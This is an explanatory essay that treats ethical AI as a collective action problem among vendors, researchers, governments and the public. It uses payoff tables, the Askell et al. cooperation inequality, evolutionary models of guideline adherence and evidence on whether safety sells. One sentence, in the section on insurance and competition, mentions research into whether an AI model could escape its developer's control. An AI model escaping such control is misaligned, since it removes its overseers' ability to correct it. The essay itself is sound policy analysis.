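# Ethical AI as a Collective Action Problem among Researchers, Companies, Governments and the Public

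## What does it mean to call ethical AI a collective action problem?

Ethical AI, also called responsible AI, is the attempt to build and use artificial intelligence without unfair, unsafe or otherwise harmful results. Many of the people who build, sell, regulate or use AI say they want this. Social scientists call it a collective action problem, or social dilemma, when people want the same result but fail to produce it because each does better by leaving the effort and expense to others. Since about 2019, a small body of research has used this idea to explain why good intentions in AI so often achieve little.

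Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) open *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* with a company whose developers discover that its tool for ranking job applicants marks down members of minorities. The researchers generalised this case from the accounts of developers who had approached them at conferences. Removing the bias may make the tool perform worse, and managers may respond to the developers' complaint with indifference or a threat to replace them. If a rival sells a tool with the same bias and does not intend to fix it, the rival could sign up the company's customers during the months the company spends on the repair.

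Four groups could do something about the fault, but each faces risks or obstacles. Researchers and engineers can find it, report it and refuse to work on the tool, but they risk their jobs. The company can pay for the repair and accept the delay, but it may lose the market. A government can make every vendor test for discrimination, but inspectors cost money. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) also warn in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that AI companies can move abroad fairly easily, so a national rule may only lead countries to compete for their business. Drawing on international political economy, Reis (2025) notes in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that governments often have reasons to rely on powerful corporations rather than constrain them. The public, here the employers who buy such tools and the people who apply for jobs, can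 demand evidence, turn down untested tools, complain and vote, but all of this takes time and a knowledge of machine learning that few of them have.

Most of the harm in this case falls on applicants, who neither built nor bought the tool. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision or transaction. Repairing the tool would create a positive externality because it would help applicants, who don't pay the vendor. The vendor therefore has too little incentive to repair it.

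A public good is a benefit, such as street lighting, that nobody can withhold from others and that one person can use without leaving less for anyone else. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* applies the term to the safety of advanced AI. In *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, the philosopher Tim Juvshik calls AI itself a public good, which seems too broad, since a vendor can refuse its software to people who do not pay. The lower risk from careful development fits the definition better, as does public confidence in hiring tools if the vendors' testing justifies it.

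The rival profits from that confidence without doing any testing. This is free riding, which means benefiting from others' contributions without making one's own. Juvshik compares it to riding a city's subway without paying, which works only as long as most other passengers pay. If neither vendor repairs its tool, there is no confidence to exploit and nobody rides free, but the same incentive prevented the repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* counts both outcomes as forms of one problem.

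Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem as a situation in which everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each party believes it does better by defecting. In AI, cooperating means accepting the burden of responsible development, which is building AI with enough testing, safeguards and restraint to keep its risks to users and others tolerable. Defecting means avoiding that burden.

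A situation is a collective action problem only if "all would be better off" cooperating. If both vendors earn more by selling biased tools than they would if both fixed them, they have a conflict of interest with the applicants rather than a collective action problem with each other, and trust between the vendors will not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about climate change. People who are old and rich today pass most of the damage on to the young and the future poor, so they are not worse off for having failed to cut emissions. Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, say they believe that many AI companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society. How far the collective action analysis applies to companies depends on whether that belief is true.

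### Two games

We can state the problem precisely with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each cell below shows invented profits in millions of dollars, the company's first and the rival's second. We assume that two repaired tools earn more than two biased ones because scandals and lawsuits shrink the market for both vendors.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival repairs | Rival does not repair |
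|---|---|---|
| **Company repairs** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Company does not repair** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival repairs its tool, the company earns 3 by repairing its own and 5 by not repairing it. If the rival does not, the company earns 0 by repairing and 1 by not repairing. The company earns more by not repairing in both cases, and the rival can reason the same way, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to repair does not solve it, because a company that breaks the promise while the other keeps it gains 2.

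If employers could compare test results, the only vendor selling a biased tool would lose most of its customers and earn 2 instead of 5, with the other payoffs unchanged.

| Assurance game | Rival repairs | Rival does not repair |
|---|---|---|
| **Company repairs** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Company does not repair** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Repairing is now best if the rival repairs, and not repairing is still best if the rival does not. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. What the company should do depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to repair. If that probability is *p*, repairing brings 3*p* on average and not repairing brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so repairing is better when *p* is above one half. In the first table, repairing also brings 3*p*, but not repairing brings 1 + 4*p*, which is larger whatever the value of *p*. The advantage of not repairing is greatest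 there when the company is certain that the rival will repair.

The two games call for different remedies. In the assurance game, a believable report on the rival's tests may be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs. With a fine of 3 on every biased tool, a company that defects alone would earn 2 instead of 5, and two defectors would each lose 2, so each company would do better to repair its tool whatever the other did. But fines need inspectors, and the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, stressed that everyone then ends up with less than cooperation without enforcement would have given them. If inspection costs each company 1, both finish with 2, which is still better than the original 1. If it costs more than 2, they would have done better to leave the problem alone. Askell and colleagues add that any change to the payoffs or probabilities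 that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse.

Repetition can turn the first game into something close to the second. Suppose the vendors bring out a new tool every year, and each permanently stops making repairs once the other has cheated. Over three years, a company that cheats in the first year earns 5, then 1, then 1, for a total of 7, while steady cooperation earns 9. This works only if the companies don't know which year will be the last, because in a known final year either could cheat without fear of retaliation.

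An outside observer would find it hard to tell which game the vendors are in, because two companies selling biased tools look the same in both. The games differ in what each company would do if it were sure the other had fixed its tool. In the first table it would still defect, because it would gain by being the only one not to make the repair, while in the second it would cooperate, and it holds back only because it fears being the one that loses out.

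Cooperation among companies does not always benefit others. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is a collective action problem for the companies in it, and that customers gain when the companies fail to solve it. Applicants benefit when two vendors agree on a testing standard, but the same vendors would be cheating their customers if they agreed on a price.

### Larger groups

Two vendors can at least watch each other, but cooperation is harder in a large group. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people will hardly manage it, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. The economist Mancur Olson built a general theory on this idea in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose an independent test of the hiring tool costs $10,000 and would bring applicants fairer treatment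 worth $100,000 in total. If there are five applicants, each gains $20,000, so any one of them could pay for the whole test and still come out ahead. If there are 10,000, each gains $10. They could split the bill at a dollar each and all be $9 better off, but no one person's dollar determines whether the test takes place, so each has a reason not to contribute.

Olson concluded that in a democracy, small, tightly knit groups tend to win out over large, loosely organized ones. For example, a handful of AI vendors will find it easier to lobby together than millions of job applicants will. Olson's remedy was to give people a private benefit for taking part, as trade unions do when they offer their members cheaper insurance.

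The best-known illustration of the problem is "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), by the biologist Garrett Hardin. Herdsmen share a pasture, and each keeps all the profit from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. In Dawes's numerical example, ten bulls on a common weigh 1,000 pounds each, and adding an eleventh reduces the weight of each to 900 pounds. The herdsman who added it now owns two bulls weighing 1,800 pounds together, a gain of 800, while the total weight of the herd has fallen from 10,000 pounds to 9,900. A pasture is not a public good in the strict sense, because grass that one animal eats is gone for the others. Public trust in AI may be more like a pasture than like street lighting in this respect, since each careless product can use some of it up.

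Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon". The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later showed that there were other solutions. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that Hardin's pasture was open to anyone, whereas Ostrom documented fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities with defined membership had long sustained under their own rules.

Dawes also gave the standard definition of a social dilemma, as a situation in which each person gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the others do, but all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect. This definition fits the first table above but not the second, where defecting no longer gives a higher payoff if the other side cooperates. Askell and colleagues loosened a similar definition to require only that defecting look better to each party, given what it expects the others to do.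 The looser version suits AI, where much of the argument is about what rivals will do.

However, people don't act only on their own payoffs. Dawes remarked that few of us would choose $500 for ourselves and nothing for a friend over $498 for each. People who care about others, or about their own conscience, may cooperate even when they would earn more by not cooperating. People also dislike having others live off their efforts, and may refuse to contribute even when contributing would benefit them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the "sucker effect".

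### How the idea reached AI

Askell and colleagues applied the idea to companies, which may cut back on safety in order to be first. LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, applied it to ethics guidelines, which require some sacrifice to follow and which nobody enforces. Strümke and colleagues applied it to the individual developer, who has to choose between a job and doing the right thing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled two countries racing to build AI that could replace human thought in most or all economic and military work. These writers do not all mean quite the same thing. Strümke and colleagues require only that universal good conduct be best for society and too great a sacrifice for the individual. That would include cases in which developers as a group lose by behaving well,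 which Dawes would not have called social dilemmas.

De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, reviewed this literature and criticized it for drawing too little on the wider social science of collective action. They use "collective action" for any case in which the actions of two or more people combine to produce a result, and they separate cases by how far interests agree. De Neufville's (2021) summary of the paper gives common AI platforms as an example of interests that mostly align. A shared format for reporting bias tests would be similar, since each vendor mainly wants to use the format that the others use. In a race, interests can diverge. De Neufville writes that races may bring useful AI sooner, but that they become dangerous when the wish to be first conflicts with everyone's interest in safety. The assurance game falls somewhere between the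 two, because both vendors want the same outcome but the one that moves first may end up with 0 instead of 1.

The review sorts solutions into three kinds, and all three could apply to the hiring tool. A government could fine vendors whose tools discriminate. In a market solution, a testing firm could sell its results to employers, who would then pay less for biased tools. De Neufville notes that interests are easiest to align when a seller can restrict a good to paying customers and the supply does not run out. Test results meet both conditions. Under self-organisation, vendors or developers would set a standard and enforce it themselves. De Neufville and Baum expect no single kind to cover every case and suggest a mixture.

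*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* uses much the same three headings. Its examples of binding state rules are the European Union's AI Act, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk-management framework and the OECD's AI principles, but only the AI Act is binding. The other two are soft law, which nobody has a legal duty to follow, so they leave the payoffs in the first table much as they were.

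Some critics worry that calling something a collective problem excuses particular people from responsibility. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* discusses an open letter whose signatories include executives and co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and objects that it demands immediate action from everyone but assigns a specific obligation to no one. This is a fair criticism of the letter, but not of the theory, which concerns who would have to contribute and what each would gain. De Neufville also distinguishes situations that depend mainly on one actor from those that need contributions from many. The hiring case has elements of both, because fair hiring across the whole market needs every vendor, but the managers of the first company can have their own tool repaired without waiting for anyone.

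## When does it pay a company to hold back?

The managers in the hiring case can repair their tool without waiting for their rival, but the repair may never earn back its cost. According to Askell and colleagues, a careful company must pay for better data, more testing and research into how its system will affect people. It may also have to sell a less capable product, such as a self-driving car with a limit on its speed, or turn down a profitable one, such as a face-recognition system that would threaten civil liberties. All of this takes time, and a less careful rival can use that time to get ahead.

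In most industries, companies get back much of the money they spend on safety. Customers avoid products they know to be dangerous. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) points out, for example, that people wouldn't pay much for a car without working brakes. A bad reputation also reduces a company's later sales, victims can sue, and regulators can impose fines. Airlines as a group even profit from strict regulation, under which governments investigate every incident.

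### Why the rewards are weaker for AI

These rewards depend on somebody being able to tell a safe product from a dangerous one, and buyers of AI mostly can't. An employer can't check a neural network for hidden bias, just as an air passenger can't check the software that helps fly the plane. Even specialists struggle to explain why a network decided as it did. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor method if the first failure is a catastrophe. The developer may also misjudge its own system and, in good faith, spend too little on safety. A regulator without good information may be too strict or too lax.

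Much of the harm also falls on people who are not customers. Courts buy software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, but defendants suffer if the software is biased. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-made intimate images of people who never agreed to them. It adds that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it devoted 69,800 words to risks for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so the omission is not surprising.

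Lawsuits can't make a company pay more than it owns. If a company worth $10 billion could cause $100 billion of damage, its owners stand to lose only a tenth of that and have little financial reason to worry about the rest. Insurance may not cover the remaining damage. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

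Regulators could make up for these weaknesses, but they would have to understand the technology in detail and keep up with it. Askell and colleagues also consider that AI might advance in sudden leaps. For example, a company that was ten years ahead of everyone else in cyberattack and defence could use its advantage before any customer complained or any court ruled, so only checks made before the harm would be of much use.

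Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell raised this objection in the abstract of a talk, *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, asking why, if competition makes AI developers cut corners, we don't see more of this in other markets. The 2019 paper answers that regulators, the industry's own rules, courts and customers make a drug company bear more of the consequences of its own failures. Together they raise the "bottom" to a level that most people accept, and companies can compete as hard as they like above it. Askell and colleagues call this only the most plausible explanation, and admit that some unidentified factor may protect drug makers and could protect AI as well. They also mention similar worries about nanotechnology in food, which supports their answer because a new industry has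 had little time to come under these pressures.

### The condition for cooperating

Without a minimum, competition can drive down spending on safety. A company that cuts its testing raises its own chance of finishing first and lowers everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut their testing too. In the extreme case, they keep cutting until even the winner gains almost nothing.

Askell and colleagues express each company's decision as an inequality. A company does better to cooperate if

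*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

Here *p* is the company's estimate of the probability that its rival will cooperate. The other letters are payoffs to the company: *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while the rival cooperates, and *d* if both defect. The left side is the company's average payoff from cooperating, and the right side is its average payoff from defecting.

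Suppose *a* = 5, *b* = 0, *c* = 6 and *d* = 2. Cooperating then brings 5*p* and defecting brings 4*p* + 2, so cooperating would be better only if *p* were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. If customers find out who skipped the tests and *c* falls to 4 as a result, defecting brings 2*p* + 2, and cooperating is better when *p* is above 2/3. If *b* also rises to 1, because some customers stay with a careful company that comes second, the threshold falls to 1/2.

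A penalty on defectors can do more. With the original numbers, a penalty of 2 on every defector lowers *c* to 4 and *d* to 0. Cooperating then brings 5*p* and defecting 4*p*, so a company does better by cooperating whenever *p* is above 0.

Five factors make cooperation more attractive, and each corresponds to one letter. The examples come from OpenAI.

| Factor | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
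| High trust | *p* rises | Companies disclose what they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | Early safety standards prevent failures and misuse |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | Electronics makers must use lead-free solder to sell in the EU |
| Low advantage | *c* falls | A non-standard USB connector fits hardly any devices |
| Shared downside | *d* falls | A nuclear accident damages the whole industry |

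The solder rule raised *b* because manufacturers that kept using lead could not sell in the EU, so they could not take customers there from those that had switched. The nuclear example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, after which the American industry set up its own inspection body. A footnote in the 2019 paper reverses the changes in *b* and *c*, but the correct directions are clear from the inequality.

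More trust (a higher *p*) favours cooperation only if *a* + *d* is greater than *b* + *c*. This condition holds for the numbers above (7 > 6) but not for the prisoner's dilemma between the two hiring vendors (4 < 5). Askell and colleagues' claim about trust is therefore too broad, since they make an exception only for games in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other.

Shared downside also has a catch, because one careless company is usually enough to cause a disaster. Suppose an accident costs both companies 2 whenever at least one of them defects. Then *b*, *c* and *d* all fall by 2, and with the original numbers cooperation is the better choice only when *p* is above 2/3. The fine of 2 made cooperation the better choice at any *p* above 0 because only defectors paid it. Harm that falls only on job applicants changes none of the payoffs, unless the company cares about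 the applicants.

Many companies presumably care to some extent about more than profit. Askell and colleagues usually treat them as if they didn't, which they find implausible but useful as a worst case, since other motives will "rarely push against" responsible development. That view of other motives may be too hopeful. A company that dislikes doing harm will value *c* and *d* less, but if it thinks its rival's system would be more harmful than its own, it will also be more anxious to avoid *b*, the outcome in which the rival gets ahead. Askell and colleagues themselves mention, in another footnote, a company that releases a system it considers worse than nothing because it expects the alternative to be worse still.

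### How realistic is the model?

The argument assumes that companies gain by being first. A pioneer can patent its inventions or keep them secret, hire scarce talent and win customers who later find it inconvenient to leave. But latecomers can copy the pioneer's research, and they know more about the market and its rules. Askell and colleagues acknowledge work arguing that the latecomers' advantages are often greater, and say they are analysing pessimistic scenarios in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. The argument also applies to a race with no end, as long as companies gain by staying ahead.

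Recent evidence on whether holding back pays is mixed. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on AI benchmarks at six to 12 months, so a company that delays a release to test it gives up an advantage that would have faded anyway. The same analysts say that the cost of switching suppliers does not fade this way, because customers build a coding tool into their own software and compliance procedures. If so, a short lead could be worth a lot when customers are choosing a supplier.

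Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much the prize for being first adds to the risk of catastrophe when companies compete. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, they take 69 months, and the chance is about 4%. Gan examines the effect of removing two factors, the prize and the companies' disregard for the danger they impose on each other. Removing the prize closes more than 90% of the gap in risk if it is removed first, and 65% on average across the two possible orders. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, these figures fall to 69% and 44%.

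These numbers don't prove that the prize exists, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario and set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The calculation shows that if companies do race that fast, the harm they ignore can't be the only reason. Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, they would publish late and keep some research private, and what they published would also inform foreign rivals.

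A second assumption is that there are two equal companies. Suppose a single defector is enough to spoil the outcome for the companies that cooperate, and a company needs to be 2/3 sure that no rival will defect. If it has one rival, that rival must be about 67% likely to cooperate. With two rivals who decide independently, each must be about 82% likely to cooperate, and with five, about 92%. In Gan's model, too, adding competitors makes each one race harder under most assumptions. When one company slows down on its own, the others also slow down, but by less.

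Inequality can make a deal harder to reach even when it would create value. Suppose cooperation raises one company's payoff from 2 to 7 but lowers the other's from 4 to 3. The total rises from 6 to 10, but the second company will refuse unless the first pays it more than 1. Askell and colleagues note that such payments make cooperation more likely, and suggest that companies could agree in advance that whoever wins will share its profits.

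The model also needs a clear line between cooperating and defecting. In one of OpenAI's hypothetical cases, a company releases an image-recognition model after limited testing because it fears a competitor will release one first. The company lacks the standards to know what full testing would involve, so it could defect without meaning to, and a rival would struggle to tell whether it had. If one company tests for six weeks and another for two, the second may be cheating or may have better tests. Even identifying safety spending is hard, since much of it also improves the product, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes.

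### Does safety sell?

That overlap is also a reason for optimism. If careful work makes a better product, a company may profit from it whatever its rivals do. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, believes the market will reward safe AI. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes her as saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has argued that a company competing in this way can start a "race to the top", according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*. If careful work were more profitable whatever rivals did, *a* would be greater than *c* and *b* greater than *d* in the inequality, so there would be no collective action problem.

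Anthropic's sales at least show that a reputation for caution need not ruin a company. More than 300,000 startups, developers and companies use Claude, according to Briefly. PitchBook credited Anthropic's coding tool with 54% of the business market for AI coding in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at nearly $17 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter.

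It is less clear that customers were paying for safety. They seem to like it, but to choose models for their quality. PitchBook says Anthropic keeps its customers because its coding tool is embedded in their systems. Mowshowitz considers 45% poor growth by Anthropic's standards and links it to several models that users disliked and a strong new one from OpenAI. A profile in Fortune has a section headed "Safety leads to sales", but also warns that market gains can quickly disappear in an industry where performance rankings shift overnight.

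*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which businesses do pay for safety. Several travel agencies use a chatbot from the same AI provider, and if it gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency therefore spends money on making the chatbot safer, and competition makes the agencies spend more than would maximise their joint profit. The provider may still spend too little, because it decides on its safety work before negotiating its fees, and the fees return only part of what that work is worth to the agencies.

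Tsoy restricts the model to everyday errors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* draws the same boundary, arguing that fierce competition should lead companies to spend considerably on preventing many kinds of accident, but not rare catastrophes, because reducing a small and very uncertain risk gives a company no reliable advantage over its competitors. A bank will pay for a chatbot that doesn't insult its customers. It has much less reason to pay extra for research into whether a later model could escape its developer's control, since a disaster would hit the bank whether it had paid or not.

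Some customers do want fewer restrictions. Nolan reports that Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump responded by announcing that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company also warned that its position on safety might bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". These warnings are weak evidence, because companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, but the president's order is good evidence that a company can lose a very large customer by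 holding back.

Safety therefore sells when it protects business customers, and companies will probably supply much of that kind of safety without any agreement. They have far less commercial reason to protect outsiders, prevent rare disasters or refuse a lucrative use, so incentives would have to change in these cases.

### Four strategies

Askell and colleagues suggest four ways to make cooperation more likely. The first is to spread accurate beliefs about the risks and about what other companies want. If two companies would both prefer to be careful but each thinks the other would not, learning the truth raises *p*. Better information can also correct a company's estimates of the four payoffs, for example if it has underestimated the damage an accident would do to the whole industry.

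The second is joint research on safety, within the limits of antitrust law. It can raise *p*, because companies that work together see what the others are doing, and it can make care cheaper. If shared tools saved each careful company 1.5 in the original example, *a* would rise to 6.5 and *b* to 1.5. Cooperation would then pay when *p* was above 1/2, even without a penalty.

The third strategy is to open development to outside scrutiny. Companies can explain their release decisions, let visitors into their laboratories or pay outsiders to find faults. This mainly raises *p*, but it can also lower *c*, since a company has less to gain from cutting corners if others will notice. Askell and colleagues recommend opening up in small steps, so that nobody gains much by cheating at any one step. They do not recommend complete openness, because it could expose private data or help people misuse a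 system.

The fourth is to reward high standards and penalise low ones, which can shift all five factors at once. Praise, criticism, purchasing decisions and legal penalties could all do this, and the paper adds early access to the newest computing hardware, an incentive specific to AI. A chip maker that served careful companies first would help them make up some of the time they spent on testing.

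## When will people follow ethics guidelines that nobody enforces?

AI ethics guidelines are soft law, and they usually carry neither a reward nor a penalty. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena counted 84 sets of principles by 2019 from companies, research institutions and public bodies, 88% of which had appeared since 2016. LaCroix and Mohseni start from this count and ask under what conditions anybody would follow such guidelines.

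All 84 documents were soft law because Jobin and colleagues searched only for soft law and other non-legal norms. Their count shows how popular voluntary principles had become, but not that binding rules were missing. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, already applied to AI systems that use personal data.

AI governance still relies mostly on soft law, which is not legally binding. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* summarises a survey of 135 countries in which 164 of 215 recent AI frameworks were non-binding. New declarations keep appearing. In September 2026, Saudi Arabia, UNESCO (the United Nations agency for education, science and culture) and a research centre on AI ethics adopted one in Riyadh, according to allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un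 déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026). On the same day, UNESCO's deputy director-general told a forum there that governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026).

When LaCroix and Mohseni wrote, there was little evidence that ethics guidelines changed anything. They cite critics who found the guidelines too vague to guide decisions, and an experiment in which a professional code had almost no influence on programmers. Thilo Hagendorff had proposed basing AI ethics on good character instead of fixed rules. LaCroix and Mohseni reply that this proposal has the same problem, because nobody enforces advice to be virtuous either.

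Newer evidence is more mixed. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies worldwide. Only 13% said publicly that they followed a formal framework for governing AI, and 72% did not report any assessment of AI's impact. Among the companies that reported following a framework, 53% cited the EU's AI Act, which is binding, and 12% cited the voluntary framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A language model took most of these answers from published documents, and companies that published nothing on a point count as not reporting it, so actual practice may be better than these figures.

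Among the businesses in Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the share with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. When asked which rules influenced them, 60% named the GDPR, but 36% named a voluntary standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and 33% named NIST's framework. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO note that such standards increasingly influence what customers buy and from whom, so following them can bring a company business. This is the kind of private benefit that Olson thought would persuade members of a large group to contribute. A general principle such as respect for human dignity brings no comparable benefit, so people need another reason to follow it.

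### A model of imitation

LaCroix and Mohseni study the problem with an evolutionary game. In the games described so far, each company works out which action benefits it most and takes it. In an evolutionary game, people tend to copy those who are doing better, so successful behaviour spreads without anyone having to calculate. Biologists use the same mathematics to study how genes spread through reproduction.

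The model has 100 researchers in random groups of *N*, which might represent laboratories or university departments. Each starts with an endowment of 1 and either cooperates by following a guideline or defects by ignoring it. Cooperating uses up a share *c* of the endowment, for example in time spent on extra checks or income from a refused contract. If the share of cooperators in a group is below a threshold, *p*\*, everyone in the group loses a share *m* of the endowment with probability *r*. Both *m* and *r* represent the researchers' beliefs about the loss and its probability, which may be wrong.

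A defector therefore ends up with 1 if the group succeeds and with 1 − *r*·*m* on average if it fails. A cooperator gets *c* less in either case, so the only reason to cooperate is that one person's choice may decide whether the group succeeds.

Suppose a group has five members and needs at least half of them, which means three, to cooperate. If three or four of the other members cooperate, the group succeeds whatever the fifth does. If none or one of them cooperates, it fails whatever the fifth does. The fifth member is pivotal, meaning that his or her choice decides the result, only when exactly two of the other four cooperate. Cooperating then prevents an average loss of *r*·*m*, so it pays when

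*r*·*m* × (the chance of being pivotal) > *c*

Let *r*·*m* be 0.5, and let each of the four others cooperate with a probability of one half. Their choices have 16 equally likely combinations, and exactly two people cooperate in six of them. The chance of being pivotal is therefore 6/16, or 0.375, and cooperating is worthwhile as long as its cost is less than about 0.19. The table gives the same calculation for other groups, and the last column shows the result when only a tenth of the others cooperate.

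| Group size | Cooperators needed | Chance of being pivotal (half cooperate) | Highest bearable cost (half cooperate) | Highest bearable cost (a tenth cooperate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.176 | 0.09 | 0.00002 |

Someone working alone always decides the outcome. In a group of 20 where hardly anyone cooperates, one more cooperator makes almost no difference, so cooperation is hard to start. It is easier to start when the group needs few cooperators to succeed. In a group of five where each of the others has a 10% chance of cooperating, one person's cooperation has a 66% chance of deciding the outcome if the group needs only one cooperator, and a 0.01% chance if it needs all five.

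LaCroix and Mohseni say they have proved that cooperation becomes harder as groups grow, whatever the values of the other parameters. This is generally right, but it doesn't hold for every increase in group size. With a threshold of one half, groups of three and four both need two cooperators. If each of the other members has a 10% chance of cooperating, a member's chance of being pivotal is 18% in a group of three and 24% in a group of four.

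Imitation works as follows. At each step the model picks two researchers at random, and the first copies the second with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(5*d*))

where *d* is the average payoff of people who behave like the first researcher minus that of people who behave like the second. If both ways of behaving pay equally, the probability is 50%. If the second researcher's way pays 0.1 more, it is 62%, and if it pays 0.1 less, it is still 38%. People in the model therefore often copy success but sometimes copy failure. There is also a one-in-ten chance of a random change at each step, which stands for experiments and mistakes.

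In groups of five with a cost of 0.1, cooperators do better than defectors only while between 24% and 76% of the population cooperates. Below 24%, one more cooperator is unlikely to make a group succeed, so cooperation declines. Above 76%, most groups succeed anyway, so defectors do better and multiply. The population can settle either near universal defection or near a mixture with about three-quarters cooperators, and chance occasionally moves it from one to the other. It spends most of its time near the mixture when the cost is 0.1, but near universal defection when the cost is 0.15.

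LaCroix and Mohseni's model has four possible outcomes. In one, only defection is stable, and in another, only cooperation is. In the other two, defection and a mixture of defection and cooperation are both stable, and the outcomes differ in which of these prevails most of the time. In groups of 20 with a cooperation cost of 0.1, defecting gives a higher payoff however many others cooperate, so the population stays close to universal defection. For people working alone, cooperating always gives a higher payoff if the cost is below 0.5, and most of them cooperate, but such universal cooperation is rare in the model.

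### Five morals for authors of guidelines

LaCroix and Mohseni draw five "morals" from this. They advise people who write guidelines to keep the burden of cooperating low, work through small and decentralised groups, let people join voluntarily, estimate the risks of failure accurately, and avoid putting many demands into one document.

The advice about cost, group size and risk follows from the inequality, but the advice about voluntary joining does not, because the model puts people into groups at random. The argument for voluntary joining is that people who want to cooperate will seek each other out. If they did this perfectly, every cooperator would end up with 1 − *c* and every defector with 1 − *r*·*m*. Cooperating would then be the better choice at any cost below *r*·*m*, or 0.5 in the example, even in a group of 20. But letting people choose their groups also lets the least careful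 people stay out of every agreement.

The case against long lists of demands is that each added demand makes a laboratory less likely to meet them all. If a laboratory has an 80% chance of meeting each of five demands, and the five are independent, it has only a 33% chance of meeting all of them. A laboratory that can sign up to one demand at a time may at least meet some.

Businesses' explanations only partly support the advice about cost. In the report by Stanford HAI, 48% of businesses named tight budgets as an obstacle to responsible AI, but 59% named gaps in knowledge. A company that doesn't know how to test a hiring tool for bias needs instructions more than a motive. Detailed guidelines could help with both problems, since a company with a tested procedure doesn't have to pay to develop one.

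LaCroix and Mohseni applied their lessons to UNESCO's draft recommendation on the ethics of AI. They saw little reason to expect it to be much more effective than the 84 documents before it. They advised UNESCO to start with a few modest goals that were easy to meet, which it could strengthen later, and to let each state work out the details, much as Canada divides power between its federal and provincial governments. They approved of how UNESCO had gathered views about risk from the public and from 25 experts in different fields.

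### What became of UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO's member states adopted the recommendation on 23 November 2021. In a brochure, UNESCO says that 193 states adopted it by acclamation and calls it "the world's most comprehensive international framework" for AI. The OECD (2026) describes its implementation as voluntary.

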